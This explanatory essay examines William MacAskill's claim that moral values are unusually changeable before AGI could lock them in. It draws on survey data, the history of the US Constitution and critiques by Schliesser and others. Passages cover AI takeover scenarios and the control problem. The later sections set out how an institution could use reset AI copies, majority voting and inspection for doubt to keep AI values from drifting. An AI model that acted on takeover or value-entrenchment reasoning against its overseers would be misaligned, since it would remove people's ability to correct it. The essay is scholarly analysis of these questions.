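# Are Moral Values Unusually Open to Change Now, Before Advanced AI Could Fix Them in Place?

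## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill asks how much people alive today can do for people who will live thousands or millions of years from now. Part of his answer concerns moral values, the views about what is good and right that guide people, governments and other institutions. MacAskill argues that the world has not yet settled on its values, that advanced artificial intelligence could fix them in place for a very long time, and that this could happen within the century. If he is right, it matters a great deal which values prevail then. The argument is part of longtermism. In an interview, Publishers Weekly's *Future People Count* (2022), he defined longtermism as the belief that making the distant future go better is "a key moral priority of our time".

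MacAskill compares society to molten glass. He writes that it "is still malleable and can be blown into many shapes", in a passage quoted by the philosopher Eric Schliesser in a critical review, *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022). At some point the glass might cool and set into a beautiful or deformed shape, or it could shatter first. MacAskill calls a society plastic while its prevailing values could still settle in many different ways and people can influence which way they go. The decline of slavery gives an idea of how far values can move. The end notes to *What We Owe The Future* quote the historian Adam Hochschild, who wrote that well over three quarters of everyone alive at the end of the eighteenth century lived in some form of slavery or serfdom. Today, about 0.5 percent of people live in forced labour or forced marriage.

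Real glass cools by itself, and here the comparison gives out. Moral views have shifted for thousands of years without setting worldwide, so MacAskill has to name something that would make them set. Spelled out, his argument has four premises, and any one of them could be false while the others hold:

1. The values that prevail in the world are fluid now.
2. Artificial general intelligence could end that fluidity.
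3. This could happen within the present century.
4. It could happen before moral thinking has matured, so that the world ends up with values people would have rejected after more thought.

For the premise about fluidity to hold, rival moral worldviews must be competing with no winner yet, and people must be able to affect which of them gain ground. MacAskill asserts both when he likens the present to China's Hundred Schools of Thought, an ancient period of competing philosophies. The second condition matters because people would have no reason to act if they couldn't influence the outcome.

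Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual tasks people can, at least as well. MacAskill argues that writing gave ideas influence over thousands of years, and that AI could extend this to millions. He uses the term AGI loosely. His end notes explain that he chose it because it is probably the most common label, and that values could also become fixed through the combined effect of many separate AI systems, or through AI that still cannot handle physical objects. An objection to the idea of one all-powerful machine therefore does not, by itself, refute the premise.

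He puts the chance of value lock-in, his term for the point when values become fixed, at more than 80 percent at some time in the future, provided civilisation lasts that long, and at more than 10 percent this century. The 80 percent figure does not assume that a single value system wins. He also warns that one could reasonably hold very different views, and that he would probably disagree with several of his own estimates by the time the book came out. Someone who thinks lock-in this century is unlikely may still agree with him, because a 10 percent chance is far from a forecast that it will happen.

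Fixing values in place is a worry because people's moral thinking may still be immature. If people had already worked out the right values, locking them in would be harmless, maybe even desirable. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes MacAskill urging humanity to make "as much moral progress as possible before any point of lock-in". MacAskill's ideal is the "long reflection", a period of perhaps many centuries in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, debates what is good before doing anything irreversible.

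This rests on a rather bleak view of where things go by default. MacAskill estimates that the expected value of civilisation's continuation is less than 1 percent of the value of the best future people could feasibly achieve. His colleague Toby Ord, also a philosopher, thinks that if humanity avoids major catastrophes over the next few centuries, it has about an even chance of getting close to the best future. MacAskill calls this the biggest difference between their outlooks. It affects priorities a good deal. If Ord is right, survival alone secures much of the possible value, but MacAskill's estimate implies that nearly all of it depends on what people do with their survival.

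### Unusual compared with what?

"Unusually open to change" could mean more open than in the past or more open than in the future, and the second can be true without the first. Suppose values have been about equally open to change for five thousand years and AI fixes them in place in 2080. Values are then no more open now than they were in the past, but everyone alive before 2080 has an opportunity to change them that everyone afterwards lacks. The urgency in MacAskill's argument comes from this comparison with the future. The comparison with the past helps show whether people today have a better chance of shaping the final outcome than, say, a Roman senator had.

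The present does look unusual in at least one way compared with both the distant past and a possible future, because nearly everyone can now hear from nearly everyone else. Around two thousand years ago, the Han dynasty and the Roman Empire each ruled roughly 30 percent of the world's people, by one of the estimates in the end notes, but they knew each other only through what the historian Peter Bang called "a twilight realm of fable and myth". No set of values could have become global then. If people ever settle other star systems, distance will divide them again, since a message to even the nearest system, 4.4 light-years away, would take more than four years to arrive. It is a separate question whether being so connected makes values more fluid or just more alike.

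Neither comparison implies that this is the most influential time there will ever be. Hanson reads MacAskill as claiming something close to that, namely that no period in human history matters more than roughly the next hundred years. The book's language makes this reading understandable. In a New York Times essay adapted from it, MacAskill (2022) wrote that people now "can be pivotal in steering the future onto a better trajectory". But in the book's end notes, he rejects the claim that this is the most influential time ever, cites his own article arguing against it, and instead calls the present "an enormously influential time".

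### Three measures of long-run importance

How does one compare a change in values with, for instance, a new road or a cured disease? MacAskill uses three measures. Significance is the average value that some state of affairs adds while it lasts. Persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is the degree to which it would not have come about anyway. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, give these exact definitions. Let V be the total value that a feature of the world contributes and T the time for which it exists, given that some event occurs. Let ΔV and ΔT be the differences the event makes to each, compared with what would have happened without it. Then:

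significance = ΔV / ΔT  
persistence = T  
contingency = ΔT / T

Multiply the three and everything cancels except ΔV, the value the event adds.

Their worked example covers four periods. The feature could be a legal right that would be worth 1 unit in the first period, then 2, 4 and 8. Without the event, the right would exist only in the second and third periods. The event adds the first and fourth, so persistence is 4 periods. Contingency is 1/2, because half of that time is due to the event. Significance is 4.5, the average of the 1 and the 8 that the event adds. The product, 4.5 × 4 × 1/2, is 9, the same as adding the 1 and the 8 directly.

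Lock-in matters in this framework because it makes values extremely persistent. A reformer who changes the prevailing values shortly before lock-in may affect everything afterwards, and if the outcome was still open, contingency is also high. A reformer who works just as hard a century later might win a change that lasts only ten years before the old values return.

The arithmetic is less reliable when the inputs are guesses. MacAskill and colleagues point out that multiplying expected significance, expected persistence and expected contingency does not generally give the expected value of the whole, though MacAskill says in the book that this will not be hugely important for his purposes. A related difficulty is harder to set aside. In a forum post, *Visualizations of the significance* (2022), a reader named Jakob points out that if most of the expected value sits in outcomes with a probability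 of perhaps 1 to 5 percent, good data about those outcomes will be scarce. MacAskill's own estimate of the probability of value lock-in this century is not far from that range.

### What counts as lock-in

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord introduced lock-in as something that happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that whether a change is possible depends on who might make it and which options one counts as theirs. This is hard to settle for an AI system built to dislike certain changes, because it might in some sense be able to make them but never will.

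Finnveden and his co-authors define lock-in as a drop in uncertainty. An event locks in some feature of the long-run future if there is notable uncertainty about that feature before the event, and far fewer possibilities have any real probability afterwards. These probabilities are the ones an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations run their course, though even this observer has to treat things like the weather as random.

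They call the lock-in of values "global value lock-in". Before it happens, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values. Afterwards, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. The smaller set can still contain several rival value systems, and the condition doesn't have to be permanent. A few million years is long enough to count.

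They admit that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze somebody's current best guess from a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains willing to. Both count as lock-in, so even strong evidence for lock-in is not yet evidence that something has gone wrong. To show that, the argument also needs the premise about immature moral thinking.

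By the time he wrote *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill had come to find the term "lock-in" awkward. He observes that it suggests a state nobody can escape, which doesn't fit some of the cases he most wants to describe. For example, a ruler who keeps society a certain way for a million years could still change their mind at any time. Defining lock-in as a state that persists doesn't work either, because a society might keep changing while stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust. MacAskill thinks the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* is the best available, but it doesn't specify exactly when uncertainty becomes "notable" or its reduction "significant", so lock-in on this definition is a matter of degree.

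He calls this persistent path-dependence. An effect qualifies if it could easily have gone otherwise, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes the expected value of the future. His example is whether the United States or China becomes the dominant power after the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The winner's system of government might later change dramatically, but which country won could still make a lasting difference to how well things go.

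Along with the new term, MacAskill introduces the image of a roulette wheel. He uses it to answer critics who say that history has always been in flux, so the effects of present choices will fade. The wheel is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball always settles in a slot. The analogy shows only that past flux is compatible with a settled future. It gives no reason to think the flux is coming to an end, and for that he relies on AI.

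The change of terms also makes the thesis easier to satisfy, because an event can change how the very long run is likely to go without confining all powerful actors to a narrow set of values. MacAskill now expects the variance in the value of the future, roughly the spread between how well and how badly things might go, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. His earlier figure of 10 percent was the probability of an event, so the new figure is not an upward revision of it.

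### Where the idea came from

MacAskill's argument joins two older ideas. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit wrote that we live during the hinge of history. He saw science and technology changing the world faster than ever and soon letting people transform themselves and their successors. He thought humanity would survive its most dangerous and decisive period if it acted wisely in the next few centuries. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Beckstead coined "trajectory change" for any very long-lasting change to the value of the world. MacAskill adopted the term, with Beckstead's permission, and narrowed it to changes in how good civilisation is on average, leaving out changes in how long it lasts.

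The other line of thought comes from computer science. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would overtake people and take control, and remarked that "there would be no question of the machines dying". Turing's wartime colleague I. J. Good described in the 1960s how machines that design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the safety of such systems, asked in 2001 how to build a "friendly AI", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the same difficulty the "control problem" in *Superintelligence* (2014). In the scenario most people associate with the book, a single AI quickly surpasses all of humanity and takes over the world to pursue goals that nobody would have chosen for it.

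MacAskill's 2022 book shifted the emphasis from the AI's goals to its owners' goals. MacAskill put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI (AI whose aims conflict with human preferences) at around 3 percent this century, and wrote that he was much more concerned than Ord about the lock-in of bad human values. Hanson doubts that the book moved very far from Bostrom's position, because he thinks a sudden takeover by one AI is the only scenario in it that comes close to producing permanent control.

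MacAskill has since turned most of his attention to AI. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit he cofounded, that he now works on "AGI preparedness" and takes seriously the prospect of human-level AI within a few years. His essay series *Better Futures* (2025) argues for improving the futures in which humanity survives, not just making survival more likely. He gives the example of an 80 percent chance of survival and a surviving future only 10 percent as good as it could be. Eliminating the risk of not surviving would then gain 20 percent of 10 percent, or 2 percent of the value of the best feasible future. Making the surviving future as good as possible would gain 80 percent of the missing 90 percent, or 72 percent. In the near term he hopes for "viatopia", his word for a state of the world from which society can steer itself towards a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be.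 He thinks it would be a great mistake to choose an ideal society now and aim for it.

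## Are values more changeable now than at other times?

In a passage that Schliesser quotes, MacAskill calls the present "the global equivalent of the Hundred Schools of Thought", a period in Chinese philosophy that lasted from roughly the sixth century BC until the state of Qin conquered its rivals in 221 BC. During this period, Confucians, Mohists and other thinkers competed for influence over China's rulers. MacAskill thinks Chinese culture could have taken many shapes then. By the Song dynasty, which began in 960, he thinks change was still possible but much harder.

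The comparison with China's Hundred Schools of Thought is looser than it sounds. MacAskill concedes in the end notes to *What We Owe The Future* that the name is a bit of a misnomer, since arguably only the Mohists and Confucians had formal schools and the doctrines overlapped considerably. Values in China also took a very long time to become fixed. Nearly 1,200 years separate the Qin conquest from the Song dynasty, and in between Buddhism arrived from India and won a mass following.

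Schliesser adds that this era is also known as the Warring States period, and he thinks rival doctrines could flourish then because no empire existed to impose a single one. He sees the same mix of war and new ideas in Machiavelli's Italy. This partly supports MacAskill's case, because the world today has nearly two hundred states and no emperor. But Schliesser argues that anyone who values plasticity should study the institutions that prevent empire and keep cultures diverse, and he thinks MacAskill shows little interest in them.

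### The US Constitution

MacAskill calls the general pattern "early plasticity, later rigidity" and gives the US Constitution as an example. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Will MacAskill* (2022), that norms are open to change while people are forming a new institution, and that the norms they choose can then last. The dates he relies on are correct. Delegates drafted the Constitution in 116 days, between 25 May and 17 September 1787, and it took effect in March 1789. The states had ratified eleven amendments by February 1795, but have ratified only one in the last fifty years.

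Even that amendment was something of a fluke, as the end notes to *What We Owe The Future* recount. James Madison proposed it in 1789, but too few states ratified it at the time. In 1982 Gregory Watson, a student at the University of Texas, argued in a term paper that it could still become law because it had no deadline. He then campaigned for it until enough states had ratified it in 1992. No newly written amendment has succeeded since 1971.

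The full record, though, doesn't look much like cooling glass:

| Years | Amendments ratified |
|---|---|
| 1789–1795 | 11 |
| 1796–1864 | 1 |
| 1865–1870 | 3 |
| 1871–1912 | 0 |
| 1913–1933 | 6 |
| 1934–1960 | 1 |
| 1961–1971 | 4 |
| 1972–2026 | 1 |

Ten of the first eleven amendments were adopted together as the Bill of Rights, so the early count overstates how often Americans changed their minds. After that, long periods with few amendments alternated with bursts of them. An observer in 1860 would have seen one amendment in 65 years and might well have concluded that the Constitution had become fixed. Five years later the states abolished slavery by amendment, but only after a civil war.

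Values can also change under a text that is hard to amend. American views on race, women and homosexuality have all changed enormously while the Constitution has changed little, partly because judges read the old words in new ways. Some of the people who wrote the Constitution expected both the text and the country's values to keep changing. According to *The Philosophy of Amendment*, they thought the Constitution would improve with age, much as ships and telescopes did. The Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia took nearly the opposite view. He said its whole purpose was "to prevent a future society from doing whatsoever it wants to do", as quoted in Harvard Gazette's *Constitution was made to be amended. So what's stopping us?* (2026).

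The example shows that an institution can preserve its founders' choices. It gives much less reason to think that the world's values are at an early stage now, because the moral views of eight billion people, unlike a constitution, have no founding date or fixed procedure for amendment.

### MacAskill's two reasons

When Patel asked why the present should count as a moment of plasticity, MacAskill gave two reasons. First, the world is unusually connected by historical standards, while people still hold very diverse moral views. They can argue with each other instantly, and he finds it plausible that any one of many sets of views could become the most popular. Second, this openness could plausibly end within decades if a single global culture, or a world government that wanted conformity, had the technology to preserve itself.

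The prospect that advanced AI could fix values in place supports only the claim that values are more changeable now than they will be later. The claim that they are more changeable now than in the past has to rest on connection and diversity. Values might change under those conditions, but the conditions don't show that values are changing faster or that anyone can steer them.

### Four meanings of "plastic"

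It helps to separate four things that the word "plastic" can mean here:

- **Diversity:** people hold many different values at the same time.
- **Speed:** the values that prevail are changing quickly.
- **Persuadability:** people who set out to change others' values can succeed.
- **Openness:** nobody could reliably predict which values will prevail in the end.

MacAskill defines plasticity in terms of openness and persuadability. The diversity of values and the speed at which they change matter mainly as evidence of these two, and they can be poor evidence.

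Values can change quickly even when the outcome is predictable, as birth rates may illustrate. People nearly everywhere have fewer children as their countries modernise, and Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, mention a popular theory that the economic pressure to have children eases as countries grow richer. If attitudes to family size followed the same course, they would change fast without campaigners, and a demographer could forecast the result. In a dictatorship with one official creed, there is no public diversity, and values may not change for decades. Yet the outcome may be wide open because, as MacAskill told Patel, the course of such a society depends heavily on one person's personality and beliefs.

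### Are countries' values growing apart?

Diversity is the easiest of the four to measure, at least for recent decades. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, of the University of Chicago, used the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their values since 1981. They analyzed the 40 questions about values that appeared in every round, using answers from 406,185 respondents in the 76 countries with more than one round of data. They scaled the answers to each question from 0 to 1, averaged them by country, and calculated how widely the country averages were spread in each round.

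Jackson and Medvedev found that the spread between countries grew for 27 of the 40 questions, whereas it should have shrunk if globalisation were making everyone's values alike. It grew most on questions about personal freedom and obedience. The increase was 141 percent for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 percent for prostitution, 61 percent for euthanasia, and 42 percent for whether children should learn obedience. When interviewers first asked, 39 percent of Australians and 32 percent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the most recent round, 18 percent of Australians and 49 percent of Pakistanis did.

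The set of participating countries changed over time, which alone could have produced the apparent divergence. To check this, Jackson and Medvedev looked at 33 countries that took part in the 1990s, the 2000s and the 2010s. These countries' values were further apart in both later decades than in the 1990s, but the gap did not change significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s, so most of the divergence seems to have happened in the earlier rounds. Neighbouring countries have become more alike, and Jackson and Medvedev found no general trend in how much people within a country disagree.

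Countries' values can grow further apart partway through a convergence, so the growing spread does not show that no set of values is winning. If every country will eventually accept homosexuality but rich Western countries get there first, the gap will widen while they move and close once the others follow. Hong Kong and Canada fit this pattern so far. Between 2000 and about 2020, acceptance rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap widened by half although both became more accepting. Pakistan does not fit it, because it moved away from Australia on obedience. The averages for Asia and Africa do not fit it either, because they hardly moved on the seven questions where countries diverged most.

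In *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, the psychologist Thomas Talhelm (2026) suggests why the gap may not close. He compares modernisation to water on a seed. Wealth lets people act on values they already hold, so societies that start with different values grow further apart. He relies on the same World Values Survey analysis, reporting that the spread across all 40 questions rose by 28 percent, and adds a comparison within China. Growing paddy rice forced villagers to cooperate more than growing wheat did, and China's rice regions are still more collectivist, with fewer divorces and fewer people living alone. Between 1982 and 2020, as the country grew rich, the correlation between a province's history of rice farming and its collectivism rose from 0.18 to 0.38. This rise is suggestive, but with only about thirty provinces it could easily be noise.

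There is also evidence for convergence. Talhelm himself cites an estimate that a language dies out every ten days, and presumably some cultural difference disappears with it. LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026) describes Cindel White and Michael Muthukrishna's analysis of nearly 270,000 responses to the World Values Survey from 95 countries. In 70 percent of the countries, people with more education held values significantly closer to those of Americans. More education was not associated with values closer to those of China, Russia or India. If education itself causes the difference, its spread should move values around the world closer to American ones. But the comparison can't establish causation, since people who stay in school longer may have held different values from the start.

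MacAskill's end notes give further examples of how much values differ between countries. After noticing a survey in which Indians were unusually favourable to genetic enhancement, he asked two psychologists, Lucius Caviola and David Althaus, to check the result. They surveyed 164 Indians and 167 Americans, and found that 49 percent of the Indians thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to make the baby more intelligent, compared with 14 percent of the Americans. So the claim that the world holds diverse values is well supported, but no survey goes back far enough to show whether values are more diverse now than in, say, 1500.

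### How fast can a moral view change?

American opinion on same-sex marriage has changed about as fast as opinion on any moral issue with a long polling record. Gallup (2026) has asked Americans since 1996 whether the law should recognise such marriages as valid. That year, 27 percent said yes. Support first passed 50 percent in May 2011, reaching 53 percent. It rose to 60 percent in May 2015, just before the Supreme Court made same-sex marriage legal nationwide, and to 71 percent in 2022.

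Some of the movement in the early years may be due to how Gallup asked the question. Until 2005 most versions used the word "homosexuals" rather than referring to same-sex couples, and the preceding questions also affected the answers. Support was 42 percent in May 2004, when the question followed others about gay rights, and 32 percent in July, when it did not. But an effect of that size could not account for a rise of 44 points.

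Support then fell from 71 percent in 2023 to 69 in 2024, 68 in 2025 and 65 in May 2026. The latest poll covered 1,001 adults and has a margin of error of 4 points, so a six-point drop between two polls would be barely distinguishable from chance. Three declines in a row are harder to attribute to chance, and the fall is concentrated among Republicans. Their support went from 55 percent in 2021 and 2022 to 37 percent, about its 2015 level, according to Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026). FOX 13's *Support for same-sex marriage hits new low, poll shows* reports that support among independents dropped six points to 67 percent over roughly the same period, while support among Democrats stayed at 87.

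MacAskill told Patel that moral change used to take centuries and can be much faster today, and he gave gay rights as an example. The poll numbers show that a view can go from fringe to majority in less than twenty years. They don't show that this speed is new, because there are no polls from France in 1789 or Germany during the Reformation, when moral and religious views also changed quickly. Gay rights is also a poor guide to how views on other issues change, because it was chosen as an example of fast change. In Gallup's polling, for instance, the share of people who consider changing one's gender morally acceptable fell from 46 percent in 2021 to 38 percent in 2026.

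### Can anyone steer it?

Public opinion can change a lot without anyone changing their mind, because older people die and younger people with different views replace them. This must explain part of the long rise in support for same-sex marriage, since 78 percent of adults under 35 supported it in Gallup's 2026 poll, against 52 percent of those aged 55 and over. But it can't explain all of the rise. Everyone in the older group was already an adult in 1996, when only 27 percent of all adults were in favour, so many of them must have changed their minds.

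The recent fall is even harder to explain by generational replacement, since young people are the most favourable. *Pride Losing Its Stride?* (Perrotta, 2026) quotes Gallup's observation that the change came "as conservative leaders have pushed back" against diversity programmes. The timing of the fall and its concentration among Republicans are consistent with those leaders having caused it, but don't prove that they did. Some supporters of same-sex marriage may also have stopped calling themselves Republicans, which would lower the party's figure without anyone changing their mind.

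If political leaders did cause it, that is a mixed result for MacAskill. People's values could be changed, but the change could reverse within a few years, and people would be following their party rather than weighing arguments. He told Patel that the best moral arguments do affect what people believe but are, unfortunately, "a weak force". As an example of how much timing matters, he said that the philosopher Peter Singer was already arguing in the 1970s that people should give most of their income to help the very poor, but the idea attracted little support until around 2010, when the internet helped like-minded people find each other.

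MacAskill cites the abolition of slavery as a case where persuasion changed history. He gives much of the credit to a small group of Quakers, above all the eighteenth-century campaigner Benjamin Lay. Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, thinks this account is badly one-sided. He complains that MacAskill emphasizes "moral entrepreneurs" over politics and violence, never names Toussaint Louverture, who led the slave revolt in Haiti, and leaves out Lincoln. If slavery ended mainly because of revolts, wars and payments to slave owners, abolition is weaker evidence that argument can change moral values.

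MacAskill's end notes are more balanced than the story Schliesser objects to. They quote the historian Michael Taylor, who attributes Britain's abolition of slavery in 1833 to the collapse of the Tories, pressure from antislavery societies, and violent resistance by enslaved people that finally convinced the public. They also describe a mass campaign in 1814, when British abolitionists learned that their foreign secretary might let France resume its slave trade. In little more than a month, they gathered about 750,000 names, roughly one adult in eight, on some 800 petitions, and he felt compelled to raise the matter in the peace talks.

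The petition is good evidence that organised people could influence policy on a moral question more than two centuries ago, before telephones or the internet. But showing that values are more open to persuasion now would require a comparison of similar campaigns across periods, which MacAskill's examples do not provide. AI systems may be changing how persuadable people are, which a later section discusses.

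### Is the outcome still open?

MacAskill's argument depends most on openness, which surveys cannot measure. Researchers can only ask whether history could have gone differently and whether current forces lead to a single outcome.

MacAskill thinks history could have gone very differently. He told Patel that if the Nazis had won the Second World War, people today might be congratulating themselves on their moral progress. In the end notes he imagines rerunning history a hundred times until technology reaches today's level. He thinks at least 1 percent of the world's people would still be enslaved in probably from 10 to 90 of those reruns. He draws on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who argues that Britain's antislavery campaign "need not have developed when it did". Brown suggests that if Britain had kept its American colonies, slaveholders on both sides of the Atlantic could have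 joined forces against abolition.

If this is right, values were also open in the eighteenth century, and the present is not special in that respect. Evidence that values are open now has to come from the present. On one influential view, economic growth pushes all societies towards individual freedom and democracy, so the eventual result is fairly predictable. Jackson and Medvedev's findings count against a simple version of that view, since growing richer went with more liberal values in the West but not in most other places. Their study may be most useful to MacAskill because it weakens one of the main reasons for thinking the future is closed, though it doesn't show that the future is open.

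### Schliesser's objection

Schliesser objects that MacAskill never offers a measure of how plastic a society is, or thorough evidence that ours is unusually plastic. He adds that MacAskill undermines his own claim by worrying elsewhere in the book about "homogeneity", "modern secular culture" and a "single global culture". A commenter on Schliesser's review finds it bizarre to call an age of global capitalism and Western entertainment diverse, saying that values varied much more before European colonisation.

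One can defend the claim that values are diverse against the charge of homogeneity in two ways. First, national averages have moved apart since 1981 on most of the questions that Jackson and Medvedev studied, so the world is less uniform than its films and shops suggest. Second, some of the uniformity that worries MacAskill is in policy. For example, one of the passages that Schliesser criticises is about governments' similar responses to Covid-19, and governments can respond similarly even when their citizens disagree deeply about morality.

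A defender of MacAskill's claim can grant that the world was more diverse before colonisation, because the claim is about diversity combined with contact. Most cultures then had never heard of one another. The Aztecs and the Ming dynasty, for example, were not competing for anyone's allegiance. But contact may reduce diversity, in which case the combination won't last even without AI. Contact could also keep values diverse while making them harder to change by persuasion. Talhelm describes an argument by the political scientist Samuel Huntington that meeting other civilisations makes people more aware of their differences and more attached to their own identity.

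The complaint about measurement is broader, and it is largely fair. Researchers have measured the diversity of values since 1981 and the speed of change on a handful of issues. The evidence on persuadability consists of historical cases whose causes are disputed, and the evidence on openness consists of MacAskill's own estimates. None of this supports ranking the present against earlier centuries. Defenders can best respond by dropping the ranking, since the urgency in MacAskill's argument comes from comparing the present with the future. A view held by 27 percent of Americans in 1996 became the majority view, which is enough to show that values can still change. The argument then depends much more on the claim that something will stop values from changing.

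### Were earlier societies freer?

The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow raise a different challenge. In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), they argue that people in many earlier societies could change their social arrangements far more freely than people can now, and they ask how humanity got "stuck". They think most people have since lost three freedoms: to move away, to disobey orders, and to create new forms of social life. For example, some peoples of the North American Great Plains set up a police force with powers of punishment for each buffalo hunting season and dissolved it afterwards, so they knew from experience that their institutions were optional.

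If Graeber and Wengrow are right, MacAskill has the history backwards, at least on how fast change happens and how able people are to bring it about deliberately. On their account, values were easiest to change thousands of years ago and have been getting harder to change ever since, a trend that began long before computers. Schliesser also cites their book on the many cultures that did without slavery, to challenge MacAskill's picture of slavery as nearly universal. MacAskill does acknowledge in his end notes that highly egalitarian hunter-gatherers have no slaves, and that slavery probably became widespread only after people settled down to farm.

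Graeber and Wengrow's claim that we are stuck has the weakness that Schliesser finds in MacAskill's claim: it lacks a meaningful empirical measure. Another reader of Schliesser's review points this out and calls the idea "quite nonsensical". Graeber and Wengrow give many examples of flexible societies, but these don't show how common such societies were.

The defender can also say that these examples mostly describe institutions, which people may rearrange without changing their values. A group that disbands its police every autumn and re-establishes them every summer is changing quickly and deliberately, but it is alternating between two familiar arrangements, so the outcome is predictable. However free such a group was, its choices had no effect on people on other continents, so it could not have decided which values would prevail worldwide. A moral movement today might have that reach,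 but each of its members is one of eight billion people and would probably have had far more say over the rules of a band of hunters.

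## Could AI keep a set of values unchanged for a very long time?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would provide a way to enforce lasting influence. With it, they think, an institution could faithfully pursue any of a wide variety of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They mention the Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten as a ruler who seems to have wanted lasting influence but had no way to enforce it. He tried to end the worship of every god except Aten, the sun disc, and built monuments with names like "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After he died, Egyptians gradually went back to their old religion and tore many of the monuments down.

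The argument requires only AGI that costs no more than human workers, not superintelligence. It also assumes an institution with the power to defend itself, and the next section discusses whether anyone would have such power. The claim doesn't cover a few values, such as opposition to lock-in itself.

### How an institution could do it

The institution first needs a record of its values that can settle questions nobody has thought of yet. Texts do this badly. People still consult the Bible, but it doesn't record enough of its writers' views for anyone to know what they would have thought about gene editing. Finnveden and his co-authors would store values in whole minds instead. If scientists learn to emulate a human brain on a computer, the stored mind could be a founder's own. Otherwise it could be an AI system that has spent a long time asking the founders how their principles apply to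 edge cases. Later officials could then ask this mind about a new dilemma instead of arguing about the wording of a document.

Next, the institution has to copy the mind without introducing errors. A digital mind is a very long string of digits, and hardware faults occasionally change one. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and go with the majority. Suppose there are three copies of a digit, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong, and the chance of that is:

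3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is about 0.03 percent, roughly a thirtieth of the error rate of a single copy. With five copies it falls to about 0.001 percent, and with eleven to less than one in two billion. Because the error rate shrinks exponentially as copies are added, a fairly small number of copies can protect data for a very long time if computers keep checking and repairing them.

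The same method works for calculations. Several machines do each part of the work, and the most common result goes on to the next part. If the original calculation takes *w* operations, the protected version takes a number proportional to *w* log *w*, a result that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s. Doubling the length of the original calculation therefore only slightly more than doubles the number of operations in the protected version.

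Even with perfect storage, an AI system's values could change as it learns, and a system that works for centuries has to learn new things. If its values were in a separate file that learning never touched, the institution would only need to protect that file. But human values seem to consist of many heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought, and AGI's values may be similar.

So the proposal is to consult a fresh copy of the stored mind for each hard case. The institution starts the copy exactly as the founders left it, tells it only what it needs to know, and asks for a judgment. The copy has had no chance to drift. In his 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court.

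For routine work, the institution could frequently reset its AI systems to a thoroughly tested state. But some jobs need long experience. An AI researcher might have to think about a problem for years, so copies that had spent much less time on it would check each insight or design before anyone used it. These copies wouldn't always know which action was best, but they could block catastrophic ones.

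Someone still has to decide what to tell a reset copy, and a slanted briefing could produce a slanted judgment. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest starting several copies, briefing them in different ways, letting some advise on how to brief the others, and then having them all discuss the case. Many copies with slightly different backgrounds could also remove effectively random drift by judging independently and taking a majority vote. As with digits, if three judges each go wrong independently in 1 percent of cases, the majority goes wrong in about 0.03 percent.

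Finally, the institution would keep its copies in many places, so that no earthquake or fire could destroy them all. Global disasters are a bigger challenge. Toby Ord has put the risk that a natural disaster destroys humanity, or causes a collapse from which it never recovers, at about 1 in 10,000 this century. If that risk stayed the same for a million years, humanity would have only about a 37 percent chance of avoiding such a disaster, so the institution would have to be much tougher than people. *AGI and Lock-in* gives reasons to expect that it would be: biological diseases do not infect computers, and nuclear power would still work if an asteroid or supervolcano filled the sky with dust for years. To outlast the Earth, the institution would need to settle at least a few other solar systems.

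### When every copy has the same flaw

Voting helps only to the extent that the copies make different mistakes. Suppose again that each of three judges is wrong 1 percent of the time, but that half of these errors come from a blind spot they all inherited from the original mind. Voting removes nearly all of the other errors, but the judges all make the blind-spot errors together, so the majority is still wrong about 0.5 percent of the time, however many judges vote.

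Finnveden and his co-authors acknowledge that error correction assumes independent errors. In their example, it fails when a meteor hits a computer and damages every digit at once. The institution can protect against meteors by keeping another copy somewhere else, but this doesn't help if the values themselves are flawed, because the other copy has the same flaw. More accurate copying makes it more certain that every copy has the flaw.

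If the flaw was there from the beginning, the institution may preserve something other than what its founders wanted. A different kind of flaw could make the values change later. Resetting a system removes what it has learned from experience but not its original weaknesses. If some argument, perhaps a bad one, would persuade the original mind to abandon its principles, it would probably persuade a freshly reset copy too, and a thousand copies that had all heard it could vote almost unanimously to abandon them.

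The institution would have some partial defences. It could compare copies that have heard the argument with copies that have not, and treat strong disagreement as a warning. It could look inside the AI systems for signs of doubt about its principles, then change their design. If it couldn't tell which copies were right, it could keep its AI systems away from such arguments. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy, or all technological and social progress, so that few new questions came up.

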